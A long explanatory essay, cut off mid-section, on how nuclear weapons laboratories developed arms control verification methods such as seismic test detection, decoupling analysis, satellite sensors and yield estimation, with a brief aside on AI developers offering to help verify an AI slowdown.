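# How nuclear weapons laboratories built arms control verification technology, and what it suggests for AI developers

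## What is arms control verification, and why were weapons laboratories involved?

Arms control verification means gathering and judging evidence about whether a party to an agreement is keeping it. For nuclear agreements, the evidence has come from satellites, seismometers, radiation detectors and inspectors at missile bases. Much of the equipment came from laboratories that also developed nuclear weapons. From the 1960s onward, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia in the United States built instruments for treaties that restricted nuclear tests and missiles. Two Soviet weapons laboratories joined in some of this work late in the Cold War.

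Weapons laboratories are an odd place to develop verification technology. A laboratory that depends on designing and testing weapons has an obvious reason to dislike a test ban, and it can resist one fairly easily by saying that nobody could verify it. But its staff also know what a nuclear test looks like through an instrument, because they have run so many.

### The five laboratories

Los Alamos, in New Mexico, designed the first atomic bombs during the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme. Livermore, in California, opened in 1952 as a second, rival design laboratory. Sandia National Laboratories did the engineering, and in its own history it describes its original job as turning the nuclear "physics packages" from the other two into weapons that the military could deploy.

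The US government owned and funded all three laboratories but hired contractors to run them. During the Cold War, the University of California managed Los Alamos and Livermore, and AT&T managed Sandia. Some contractors have since changed, and a Lockheed Martin subsidiary was running Sandia when DeLand's *Nuclear Arms Control at Sandia* was published in 2015. The arrangement remains, however, and the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Nuclear Weapons Complex* (2021) counted nine government-owned, contractor-operated sites, including the three laboratories. The Department of Energy, its weapons branch (the National Nuclear Security Administration) and other national security agencies funded verification research, according to the National Academies' *MDV at the Department of Energy National Laboratories* (2021), where MDV stands for monitoring, detection and verification. The people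 who built weapons and those who developed ways to verify limits on them therefore often had the same employer and funder.

The Soviet state owned and ran its nuclear weapons laboratories. Arzamas-16 (now VNIIEF), in the closed city now known as Sarov, began in 1946 as a design bureau called KB-11. It built the first Soviet atomic bomb, exploded in 1949, and later the enormous Tsar Bomba, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile of the site. Chelyabinsk-70 (now VNIITF), in the Urals, followed in April 1955. According to VNIITF's *History*, the government wanted a spare centre in case of a new war and competition between the two centres.

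### What a verifier has to decide

In arms control verification, each country usually assumes that the others would cheat if they were confident enough of getting away with it. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress on technical questions, stated this assumption in the *Executive Summary* of its 1988 report on seismic monitoring. A verifier working on that assumption has to define cheating, find a trace that it would leave, and decide how strong the trace must be before anyone raises an alarm.

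It can be hard to settle what counts as a treaty violation. A 1974 US–Soviet treaty limited the yield of underground weapons tests (the energy each explosion releases) to the equivalent of 150 kilotons of TNT. Designers cannot predict yields exactly, so the two governments agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not be violations. DeLand points out that a 1987 missile treaty banned one Soviet missile but allowed another of very similar dimensions.

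An underground explosion leaves a trace by shaking the ground, but earthquakes, quarry blasts, ocean waves and rush-hour traffic shake it too. Seismologists therefore separate detection (noticing that something happened, and where) from identification (deciding whether it was a nuclear explosion). Both get harder as the explosions get smaller, and the following example, which uses invented round numbers, shows why.

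Suppose a monitoring network records every earthquake above a certain magnitude in a large country, and there are 1,000 a year. Analysts can dismiss most of them immediately because they are too deep or in an implausible place for a nuclear test. The Office of Technology Assessment put that share at over 90 percent for the Soviet Union. If analysts dismiss 90 percent, they have 100 left to examine closely. If they mislabel 2 percent of those as explosions, the network produces 2 false alarms a year.

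Lowering the detection threshold by one unit of magnitude would catch smaller tests, but the network would also record 10,000 earthquakes, because earthquakes become roughly ten times as common with each unit down the scale. Location and depth would rule out 9,000 of them as possible tests, and the same 2 percent error rate among the remaining 1,000 would give 20 false alarms. If the country also carries out one secret test a year, large enough to register at either threshold, then one alarm in 3 was real before the change and one in 21 is real after it. In practice the result would be worse, because faint signals are harder to classify and the error rate would rise above 2 percent.

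The analysts could demand stronger evidence before calling anything an explosion. Cutting the error rate to 0.2 percent would bring the false alarms back down to 2, but the analysts would then miss some real tests that look like earthquakes. Better instruments reduce this tradeoff but don't eliminate it.

False alarms can also do harm. Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* that once a dispute over compliance becomes public, each side's position tends to harden and the dispute becomes much more difficult to resolve. There is also no technical answer to how many missed violations are too many. They observe that hiding a tenth of an arsenal of 4,000 warheads matters far less than hiding a tenth of an arsenal of 100, and that even one or two hidden warheads might matter strategically in a world that had supposedly abolished nuclear weapons. Whether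 a treaty is "verifiable" therefore depends partly on what somebody thinks the other side could gain by cheating, and people who disagree about that can reach opposite conclusions from the same seismometer readings.

### Watching from outside and going in

National technical means are a state's own methods of remote monitoring, such as satellites and seismic stations outside the other side's territory. A state can use them without the other side's permission, though most treaties that rely on them forbid the parties to obstruct them, for instance by hiding missiles from satellites.

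On-site inspection means sending foreign or international inspectors to the place where an activity limited by a treaty would happen. Inspectors may arrive at short notice to check a declared missile count, or by appointment to watch a missile being destroyed. They may also live beside a factory for years and check what leaves it, or demand entry to a site where no limited activity should be happening. Usually, each side declares what it has and where, and inspectors check a sample of that data for errors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does the same for civilian nuclear material, using measurements, seals, cameras and records that are together called safeguards.

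The table lists the agreements that matter most for this history. Its dates are those of signature or opening for signature.

| Agreement | What it limited | How the parties checked |
|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water | National technical means only |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Acquisition of nuclear weapons by states without them | IAEA safeguards: declarations, inspections, sampling, seals, cameras |
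| Threshold Test Ban Treaty, 1974 | US and Soviet underground weapons tests above 150 kilotons | Distant seismic stations at first; measurements at the test site under a protocol ratified in 1990 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | All US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km; collapsed in 2019 | National technical means, inspections of bases and of missile destruction, permanent monitoring of missile production |
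| Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), 1991 | 1,600 deployed long-range missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads on each side | National technical means, data exchanges, inspections, continuous monitoring |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, 1996 | All nuclear explosions; not in force | A worldwide network of seismic, sound and radioactivity sensors; on-site inspections once in force |
| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on each side, plus limits on missiles and bombers; expired February 2026 | National technical means, data exchanges, notifications, a simpler inspection system than START's |

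The 1963 treaty was partial because the two governments could not agree on how many inspections a full ban would need. They banned the tests they could monitor from outside and still allowed underground tests. The US Senate did not consent to the 1974 treaty until 25 September 1990. Van der Vink and Paine describe how consent came only after negotiators had added extensive verification protocols.

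Verification on this scale is unusual in arms control. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) sorted 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 by the oversight they provided, and nearly 40 percent had none. The end of New START has left the United States and Russia without a treaty limit on their strategic weapons for the first time in decades. In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, the podcast hosts Lewis and Stein (2026) mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. When the six months were up, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported no dialogue in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026).

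### One side's instrument, the other side's secrets

The missile treaties mostly counted missiles, submarines and bombers, which are large and hard to hide, and used agreed rules to set how many warheads each was counted as carrying. Confirming that a particular object is a nuclear warhead is a different task. Plutonium and highly enriched uranium give off gamma rays and neutrons, so a radiation detector can identify them through a container wall, but a detailed enough reading could also reveal how the weapon works. Mayhew and colleagues report that there are several systems for handling this problem, but that no treaty has yet used one.

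The trouble is that two parties have to trust the same machine for different reasons. The host, who owns the warhead, needs to know that the machine is safe to use and leaks no secrets. Establishing this is certification. The inspector needs to know that the machine works as described and that nobody has altered it to deceive. Establishing that is authentication. (The IAEA uses the word a little differently, for checking that data are valid, as PNNL, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, cautions.)

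A common safeguard for the host is an information barrier, which is hardware and software that takes the full measurement but displays only an agreed answer, such as yes or no. This keeps the weapon's design from the inspector, but it also hides most of the evidence that would persuade the inspector that the answer is true.

Both the inspector and the host have reasons to distrust the measuring equipment. *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, a Sandia presentation (Tolk, 2007), describes the inspector's worst fear as a "hidden switch", a feature that makes the machine behave correctly during testing but give altered results in real use. Ordinary performance tests will not find it. The host worries that stray radio signals, sounds, and even the length of a measurement could reveal information about the weapon, since a short counting time would suggest a stronger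 radiation source. Their demands conflict because the inspector wants to examine the machine after the host last touched it, while the host wants nobody to touch it after its own final check.

MacArthur, Hauck and Thron of Los Alamos proposed a way around this in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (2012). The host and inspector design the machine together, and the host then certifies several identical copies. The inspector picks one at random for the visit and at least one more to take home and dismantle, leaving the rest under joint seal as spares. The two sides test the machine picked for the visit together and then use it.

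Random choice makes it risky for the host to rig a machine. Suppose the inspector randomly picks one of five copies to use and another to take home and dismantle, the host has tampered with two, and dismantling a machine always exposes tampering. The chance that the inspector uses a rigged copy and takes home a clean one is 2/5 × 3/4, or 30 percent. The chance that the inspector takes home a rigged copy, and so catches the host, is 40 percent, rising to 100 percent if the host rigs all five.

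The Los Alamos team acknowledges gaps in the scheme. A proper on-site test would need kilograms of weapon material inside the host's building, and it is hard to see how the inspector could put a test object into the machine without the host knowing which one it was. The inspector also cannot dismantle the machine that took the real measurements, because Tolk rules out that kind of examination once a device has measured a secret object. MacArthur and colleagues also assume that both governments want the agreement to succeed. That is a lot to assume, but both have some reason to act in good faith, because each can veto the design and knows that host and inspector will later swap roles.

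### Why governments turned to the bomb designers

Anyone building a sensor for nuclear explosions needs to know what a nuclear explosion emits. In the early 1960s, the weapons programmes held most of that knowledge. According to DeLand, Los Alamos and Sandia worked on the satellites of Project Vela, the American effort to detect tests from afar, because they understood the weapons and had years of practice at instrumenting tests. The laboratories also had test sites, where they could check new instruments against explosions of known size. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet teams took their instruments to each other's test sites.

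Governments also used weapons laboratories to protect secrets. Laboratory staff already held security clearances, so they could work beside a warhead without a new group of people learning its design. Certification also requires someone who knows the secret, because nobody else can tell which harmless-looking number would reveal it. This is probably the strongest argument for using weapons laboratories, and it applies equally to the Soviet ones.

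Pregenzer and Dreicer (2009), writing from Sandia and Livermore, go further in *Verification of Nuclear Arms Reductions*, calling the laboratories' role in arms control "critical" since the 1960s and essential to its future. They are reliable on what their employers built, but less reliable on whether anyone else could have built it. Others clearly could have built the seismic technology, since its methods came from the study of earthquakes. In the 1980s the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations around the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. The project recorded a chemical explosion of just 0.01 kilotons from 255 km away. Weapons designers were needed more for instruments that operated closer to the weapon itself.

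In 2026, some AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, said they want to help build tools for verifying an AI slowdown. This again raises the question of whether the people with the most relevant knowledge should build the checks on their own work.

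## How did detecting nuclear tests become possible?

The 1963 treaty did not cover underground tests, which had begun only six years earlier. On 19 September 1957, Livermore exploded a 1.7-kiloton device called Rainier in a tunnel in Nevada. It was the first nuclear test in which all the radioactive debris stayed in the rock. The motive was to avoid fallout and the delays it caused, and had little to do with arms control. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) quotes Gerald Johnson, who ran Livermore's tests, on delays of up to three weeks in 1956 while his staff waited for winds that would keep local fallout acceptable.

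Testing underground also removed most of the evidence that a distant monitor could use. A test in the air produces sound, a pulse of radio waves and radioactive dust, while a test deep enough in rock sends out only seismic waves.

The US Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons programme, announced that seismometers had not detected the Rainier test beyond 400 km. After scientists protested, it changed the figure to 3,700 km because of a recording in Alaska. That recording was weak evidence that tests could be detected at such a distance, because it contained many other wiggles of about the same size from the same day. Around ten earthquakes a day worldwide produce waves comparable to Rainier's. Analysts have to work out which wiggles at different stations belong to the same event before they can locate it or decide what it was.

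### What the experts proposed in 1958

President Eisenhower wanted scientists to agree on how to police a test ban before diplomats negotiated one. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev objected that a ban was a political question but eventually gave way, and the Conference of Experts met in Geneva in July and August 1958. In *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an inside account that the CIA later declassified, Scoville writes that Soviet delegates made detection sound easy, while Western delegates stressed the difficulties. One Soviet Nobel laureate suggested that some experimental evidence must be faulty because it conflicted with his theories.

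The experts agreed fairly quickly on tests in the air and the oceans. Underground tests were harder, and the experts had only one, Rainier, to extrapolate from. They accepted one way of telling an explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, so the first wave to arrive should lift the ground at every station. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slide past each other, pushing towards some stations and pulling away from others, so the ground should first drop at some stations. The experts wanted clear readings of this "first motion" from at least five stations around each event.

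That requirement largely determined the size of the network. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 posts, with existing earthquake stations to fill the gaps. Western delegates replied that a host country could reverse an earthquake station's readings by switching a few wires. Harold Brown of Livermore and Richard Latter of RAND, a think tank that advised the US Air Force, calculated that the world would need about 650 posts to identify 90 percent of events down to one kiloton. William Penney, who led the British delegation, proposed a compromise with a threshold of five kilotons, 160 to 170 posts on land with about ten seismometers each, and ten ships.

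Both sides accepted Penney's network. By Scoville's figures, each post needed about 30 specialists, so the land posts alone would have employed about 5,000, not counting support staff.

Even so, the network would have failed to identify about 10 percent of events at the five-kiloton level, and inspectors would have had to visit the sites. Soviet experts expected 20 such cases a year and American experts 100. Scoville acknowledged that inspectors might find little, since the radioactive debris would stay in a small volume of rock far below them. They would look for recently used shafts and excavations, and might have to drill hundreds of feet for a sample. The experts also did not settle who could order a visit. Western delegates wanted an inspection after every suspicious unidentified event, while the Soviets wanted a commission to decide case by case, with a veto for each member.

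### How many earthquakes look like bombs?

Diplomats began negotiating on 31 October 1958. The United States had conducted several more underground tests that month, in a series called Hardtack II. In January 1959 its negotiators told the Soviets that, based on the results, the Geneva network would reliably identify explosions only above about 20 kilotons, rather than 5.

The dispute turned on a conversion. Earthquakes come in magnitudes and bombs in kilotons, so the number of earthquakes that could pass for a one-kiloton test depends on the magnitude of a one-kiloton test. Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, gives the formulas that the two sides defended at technical talks in late 1959, where M is magnitude and Y is yield in kilotons:

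- American: M = 3.65 + log Y
- Soviet: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

At one kiloton, log Y is zero, so the American formula gives a magnitude of 3.65 and the Soviet one 4.2. Earthquakes are ten times as common for each unit down the scale, so the gap of 0.55 means that the American formula implies 10^0.55, or about 3.5, times as many earthquakes above the one-kiloton level. The Geneva experts had estimated 10,000 a year above that level. The Americans now said 25,000 and the Soviets 7,400, a difference almost entirely explained by the two formulas. The Soviets later cut their figure to 3,000.

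Both sides derived their formulas from the same few explosions. The Soviets left out readings from stations roughly 1,100 to 2,500 km away, in a "shadow zone" where a layer in the upper mantle bends the waves so that they reach the surface weakly. The Americans used every reading, which lowered the average magnitude. Either choice is defensible, but Barth found that the scientists divided by nationality on this and almost everything else, including the quality of the American seismograph.

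Later measurements allow a rough check of these estimates. Richards and Zavales put the number of earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more at about 7,500 a year. The later formulas they cite give a one-kiloton explosion a magnitude of 3.92 in Nevada's volcanic rock and 4.45 at the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. By the tenfold rule, about 9,000 earthquakes a year exceed the Nevada magnitude and about 2,700 exceed the Kazakh one. So the original estimate of 10,000 was about right for Nevada, and the Soviet estimate of 3,000 was about right for Kazakhstan, although the Soviet Union had not yet tested underground and could hardly have known this. The American estimate of 25,000 was too high for either site.

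For inspections, the more important number was how many events a network would detect but fail to identify. Richards and Zavales trace how the estimates changed:

| When | What the estimate counted | Events per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1958, Geneva experts | Unidentified events of 5 kilotons or more, worldwide | 20 (Soviet) to 100 (American) |
| 1959, Carl Romney, US Air Force seismologist | Earthquakes indistinguishable from 5-kiloton explosions | 700 to 3,000 worldwide, including 100 to 500 in the Soviet Union and China |
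| 1962, US research programme | Unidentified events of magnitude 4.75 or more in the Soviet Union | 10 to 15 |
| Early 1970s | Earthquakes indistinguishable from 5-kiloton explosions in the Soviet Union and China | About zero |

The 1962 row uses a higher threshold than the others, which explains part of the drop, but most of the change is real. Romney had overestimated the number of earthquakes and underestimated what a network could detect, and both errors made a ban look harder to police. The older counts of Soviet earthquakes were also poor, because they were extrapolated from 1932 and 1936 records. Newer data cut the estimate of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4 from 600 a year to 170. Large errors were likely with so few explosions to learn from, and they don't show that Romney acted in bad faith.

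### The problem of the big hole

In 1959 the Americans brought a second piece of bad news to Geneva. Albert Latter of RAND had calculated that an explosion in a large enough underground cavity would produce much weaker seismic waves, an effect called decoupling. According to Barth, RAND had studied the question because Edward Teller, the Livermore physicist and opponent of a test ban, suggested it.

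In an ordinary underground test, the device sits tightly against the rock, and the explosion sends out a strong wave as it crushes and cracks the rock. In a large cavity, the hot gas spreads out before it reaches the walls and pushes on them with less force. If the pressure is low enough, the rock flexes and springs back instead of breaking, and much less of the energy leaves as seismic waves. The National Nuclear Security Administration, or NNSA (2026), compares the effect to a stealth aircraft looking smaller on radar.

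Latter thought a cavity could shrink the signal by a factor of up to 300, so that a 300-kiloton test might look like a one-kiloton test. The theory was hard to dismiss as an invention of the ban's opponents, because Hans Bethe, one of the ban's leading supporters, presented it with Latter. The Soviets asked why a country that wanted a treaty would spend money on ways to cheat on it. One of their scientists suggested that a cavity might even make the signal stronger.

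Chemical explosions in 1960 supported Latter's idea, but the factor they showed was below the 300 he had predicted. A nuclear experiment took much longer. Project Dribble was set up to conduct one, with a planned cavity for a 100-ton explosion at a cost of $3.2 million. By 1965 the project had spent more than that without starting construction.

In the end, the researchers used the cavity left by an earlier nuclear explosion, Salmon. That 5.3-kiloton explosion, set off in October 1964 in direct contact with the salt of a Mississippi salt dome, also gave them a baseline. In December 1966 they exploded Sterling, at 0.38 kilotons, inside the cavity. After allowing for the difference in yield, they found that Sterling's seismic waves were about 70 times weaker than those of an explosion in direct contact with salt.

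A factor of 70 is still the largest reduction on record, according to a 2012 National Academies report cited in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026). The report gives a factor of 20 to 40 for other rock. Sterling was also a small explosion in a cavity, and nobody was trying to hide it. Richards and Zavales read Dribble's delays as a sign of how difficult such a test is even without secrecy. Decoupling is a real problem for a test ban, but a much smaller one than it looked in 1959.

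### Project Vela and the 1963 treaty

The bad news led to more funding for seismology. Eisenhower's science adviser asked a panel under Lloyd Berkner how to improve seismic detection, and it reported in March 1959. The panel recommended 100 seismometers at each post instead of ten, because combining many recordings makes a weak wave easier to distinguish from background noise. It also recommended unattended stations in earthquake zones, seismometers in deep boreholes, and modern instruments for 100 to 200 existing stations. The panel asked for national funding of American seismology to rise from about $0.7 million a year to about $18 million, and the government provided the money.

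The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), part of the Defense Department, ran the resulting programme, Project Vela. ARPA set the problems and paid others to solve them. Vela Uniform dealt with underground explosions. Vela Sierra used instruments on the ground to look for explosions high in the atmosphere and in space, and Vela Hotel put instruments on satellites.

The weapons laboratories did the most to equip the satellites. Los Alamos made the radiation detectors, while Sandia made optical sensors and the electronics that processed the data. DeLand describes Sandia's task as fitting the capabilities of a room-sized IBM 704 computer into less than 500 pounds. The system had to survive extreme temperatures and distinguish a bomb's radiation from natural background radiation.

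Sandia's optical sensors, called bhangmeters, detect the double flash of a nuclear explosion in the air. The fireball is bright at first, but the shock wave then heats the surrounding air until it is opaque and hides the light. As the shock cools, the fireball shines through again. The Vela satellites were launched between 1963 and 1970, and operators switched off the last one in 1984. In September 1979, one of them recorded a double flash over the southern oceans, and experts still disagree about whether it was a nuclear test.

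In the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Lab Showcases Mixing Arms Control and Development*, Roger Hagengruber, a Sandia vice president, gives too much credit to detection technology from Sandia and Los Alamos when he says it made the limited test ban possible. The 1958 experts had agreed on how to detect tests in the air, and in 1962 a US panel judged detection there and under the oceans to be adequate. The panel thought tests in outer space would be hard to detect. The Vela satellites filled that gap, but the first ones went up in October 1963, after governments had signed the treaty that summer.

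Seismology owed much less to the laboratories. The US Coast and Geodetic Survey, a civilian agency, built the World-Wide Standard Seismograph Network, whose roughly 125 stations, most of them outside the United States, recorded continuously in a standard format. University seismologists, particularly at Columbia's Lamont Observatory, did much of the early work on telling explosions from earthquakes. The weapons laboratories mainly contributed explosions of known time, place and yield. But the universities weren't independent of the military. Richards, who worked at Lamont, and Zavales, who worked at the Defense Department, acknowledge more than two decades of research support from ARPA and the Air Force.

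None of this came in time for the treaty to ban underground tests. In the winter of 1962–63, Kennedy wanted eight to ten inspections a year in the Soviet Union, but Khrushchev would accept only two or three. They also discussed "black boxes", sealed automatic seismic stations that three American and three Soviet scientists had suggested at an unofficial conference. The Americans thought seven on Soviet territory might be enough, but the Soviets would allow only three.

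That July the governments settled for a partial ban. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Rainier event* credits the treaty with establishing an international array of seismic detectors, but the treaty's five articles don't mention verification. Over the next three decades, the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week.

### How seismologists learned to tell them apart

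Seismologists can rule out most earthquakes as possible tests by their location and depth. They work out where an event started by comparing when its P-wave, the fastest seismic wave, reaches different stations. Nobody can dig a test shaft 30 km deep, so an event below that depth must be natural. Sykes and colleagues (1983), cited by Richards and Zavales, found that 90 percent of events of magnitude 4.5 or more were either deeper than 30 km or more than 25 km out at sea.

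The method depends on knowing how fast waves travel through the local rock. In 1961 the United States exploded a 3-kiloton device called Gnome about 350 metres down in a New Mexico salt formation. Seismologists estimated its depth at about 130 km, too deep for anything but an earthquake. Corrections for local rock can fix such errors, but only after someone has measured a known event in the area.

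First motion, the test that the 1958 experts relied on, turned out to be very unreliable. On many recordings the P-wave grows gradually out of the background noise, so nobody can tell whether the ground first moved up or down.

Comparing two kinds of seismic wave worked much better. Body waves, which include P-waves, travel through the Earth's interior. Surface waves travel along the surface and shake the ground slowly, about once every 20 seconds. An earthquake makes stronger surface waves than an explosion of similar strength, because a fault slips over a larger area and takes longer than the explosion's sudden push. Seismologists measure a body-wave magnitude (mb) and a surface-wave magnitude (Ms) for each event, and suspect an explosion when Ms is too low relative to mb.

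For example, an American underground test in the Aleutian Islands in 1965 had a surface-wave magnitude (Ms) of 3.9. An earthquake with the same body-wave magnitude (mb) would have had an Ms of about 6.1. Each unit of magnitude means a tenfold change in the size of the wave, so a difference of 2.2 means the explosion's surface waves were about 1/160 the size of the earthquake's.

Few cases are that clear. In Nevada the average gap between explosions and earthquakes was 0.8 units, a factor of about six, which is useful only if individual events stay close to the average. Results from 1971 showed that Nevada's explosions and earthquakes remained distinguishable down to below mb 4.

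Sykes and colleagues could identify all of the remaining 10 percent in this way. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s seismologists had reached, without the Geneva network, the capability the United States had wanted in 1963. The comparison still requires surface waves strong enough to measure, which small explosions may not produce. Seismologists also can't tell from seismic waves whether an explosion was nuclear or chemical. Finding out requires radioactive material, which may leak out as gas, or an inspection.

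### From black boxes to a worldwide network

A host that controls a monitoring station could tamper with its readings. Western delegates had pointed this out in Geneva, and the black boxes of 1962 shared this weakness. Sandia later built seismic stations that could run unattended. DeLand lists them among Sandia's work for the 1974 threshold treaty, along with encryption equipment placed down the borehole to authenticate the data. Such equipment uses a secret key to calculate a code from each batch of readings. If anyone changes the readings afterwards, the code no longer matches. The host can still be allowed to read the data and check that the station is not spying on anything else.

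However, encryption can't stop a host country from withholding data. The US State Department complained in 2020 that China had blocked access to data from monitoring stations on its territory, according to PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*.

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty finally provided for a worldwide network. Negotiators in Geneva could not reach the consensus that their rules required, so the text went to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September 1996 (IPPNW, *30 years later*, 2026). The treaty's organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, runs the network, the International Monitoring System. The plan has 337 facilities: 170 seismic stations, 11 stations that detect sound in the oceans, 60 that detect very low-pitched sound in the air, 80 that sample the air for radioactive particles or gases, and 16 laboratories. CTBTO (2026) counted 307 certified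 facilities in February 2026.

The National Academies reported that experts from Livermore, a weapons laboratory, had long-term leadership roles in developing the monitoring network and the methods for on-site inspection. Sandia, another weapons laboratory, has been working with the Air Force to modernise the US centre that processes monitoring data.

The network detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests, according to CTBTO (2026). The last and largest, in September 2017, registered magnitude 6.3. *North Korea's Underground Nuclear Tests Are Reactivating Dormant Earthquake Fault Lines* (Phelan, 2026) reports 1,399 local earthquakes since the testing began. Analysts therefore have many more small natural events to sort through near a test site they particularly want to watch.

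The CTBTO puts the network's present threshold at about 500 tonnes of TNT, a tenth of the threshold promised for Penney's network and about 3 percent of the Hiroshima bomb. Seismologists can detect much smaller explosions in places where they have recordings of earlier tests, because they can search new data for the same pattern. Liang cites a 2020 report by two Livermore experts who thought this method could reveal explosions of a few tons or less at known test sites.

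### The dispute over very small tests

In February 2026 the United States accused China of a secret nuclear test at its old test site, Lop Nur, on 22 June 2020. A US official, Christopher Yeaw, said a station in Kazakhstan 720 km away had recorded a single explosion of magnitude 2.75, according to Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026). China called the accusation groundless and a pretext for American testing.

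The public data are inconclusive. JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026) quotes the CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, as saying on 6 February that the network had detected nothing with the characteristics of a nuclear test on the day of the alleged test. Eleven days later, Floyd added that the network had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart, far below its threshold, and could not determine their cause. The published coordinates put the events about 60 km apart. That doesn't fit well with Yeaw's claim of a single explosion, though locations for such faint events are rough.

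Outside seismic evidence is also inconclusive. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found a signal that could be consistent with an explosion, but warned that earthquakes can produce similar patterns and that the two are especially hard to tell apart when the evidence comes mainly from one good station. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the arms control researcher Jeffrey Lewis found no sign of an explosion in public data.

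The United States says China muffled the test by decoupling. That could explain a weak signal, but so could a small earthquake. If decoupling reduced the signal by a factor of 70, as it did in the Sterling test, a test of several hundred tons would look like one of a few tons. But China tested in granite and other hard rock, where the National Academies expected a smaller reduction. Although the claim is possible, the public evidence falls well short of establishing it.

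In September 2026, NNSA set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to improve detection of decoupled tests, and recorded the results with seismometers, sound sensors and gas samplers. NNSA's head, Brandon Williams, said that "it takes nuclear expertise to detect nuclear activities." His claim fits the Vela satellites better than it fits seismology.

On-site inspections can't begin until the treaty is in force, which requires ratification by 44 named states. Nine of them, including the United States and China, have not ratified. In November 2026, about 250 experts from more than 60 countries took part in an inspection exercise in Namibia, Kommersant reported. The Arms Control Association, which campaigns for the treaty, counted 188 signatures in October in *The CTBT at 30* (2026). It also noted that nobody had independently confirmed American accusations of very small tests by China and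 Russia. President Trump has threatened to resume American testing "on an equal basis", which would end a moratorium that began in 1992.

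## How did the two sides agree on measuring the size of a test?

President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty on 3 July 1974, and its 150-kiloton limit took effect on 31 March 1976. Explosions that big are easy to detect and identify, but a verifier thousands of kilometres away now had to distinguish a legal test of 140 kilotons from an illegal one of 200.

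Accounts differ on how the leaders arrived at 150 kilotons. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the head of the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, then raised the figure because the defense secretary insisted on at least 150. *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (Timerbaev, 2007), by a Soviet negotiator, gives a different account, which he heard from a former aide to Kissinger. In that account, the American military wanted 600 kilotons, Kissinger and the Soviet foreign minister settled on 200, and Nixon persuaded Brezhnev to lower it to 150.

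Seismology probably didn't decide the matter in either case. Van der Vink and Paine think the Americans chose 150 kilotons mainly because it would barely disturb their weapons programme. Both sides also had almost two years to finish their biggest tests before the limit took effect. Livermore's director told the Senate in 1987 that American tests just before the deadline had provided enough data to certify the warhead yields for the new MX and Trident II missiles.

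### Turning a magnitude into kilotons

Seismologists estimate a yield in two steps. They measure the P-waves at many stations, correct each reading for distance, and average the results into a body-wave magnitude, mb. They then convert that magnitude into a yield, Y, in kilotons:

mb = a + b log₁₀ Y

The formulas of 1959 had the same form. The constant a is the magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion, and b sets how quickly the magnitude rises with yield. Seismologists can get these constants only from explosions whose yields they know. The Americans used their own tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara, and kept their exact values secret.

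The trouble was that a varies from place to place. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988) explains that the upper mantle, the layer beneath the crust, is unusually hot under Nevada. Hot rock absorbs more of a P-wave's energy. The mantle under the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, is cooler, so more of the signal gets through, and a is higher there. Seismologists call the difference between the sites the bias. (Timerbaev attributes it to the hard rock at Semipalatinsk. The rock around an explosion does affect the signal, but American seismologists thought the mantle was the main reason.)

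The Americans had seen this problem on their own territory. Their 1965 test in the Aleutian Islands, Longshot, had a yield of 80 kilotons, but the Nevada formula gave an estimate of 300 kilotons.

Seismologists could estimate the bias from outside the Soviet Union by using surface waves, which largely bypass the hot mantle. Among explosions that produced similar surface waves, Soviet tests had P-wave magnitudes about 0.3 to 0.4 units higher than Nevada tests.

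A worked example shows how much this matters. Suppose the Soviet Union conducts a legal test of 100 kilotons at Shagan River, part of the Semipalatinsk site. *Yields of underground nuclear explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR* gives a = 4.48 and b = 0.79 for that area. The test therefore has a magnitude of:

4.48 + 0.79 × log₁₀ 100 = 6.06

Subtracting a bias of 0.35 from 4.48 gives an approximate Nevada formula, with a = 4.13. An analyst who uses it on the Soviet test gets:

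log₁₀ Y = (6.06 − 4.13) / 0.79 = 2.44, so Y ≈ 277 kilotons

The legal test now looks like a violation by a wide margin, and any Soviet test above about 54 kilotons would seem to break the limit. The 0.35 correction is meant for yields near 150 kilotons, and much smaller tests may need a different correction.

### The accusations and the changing correction

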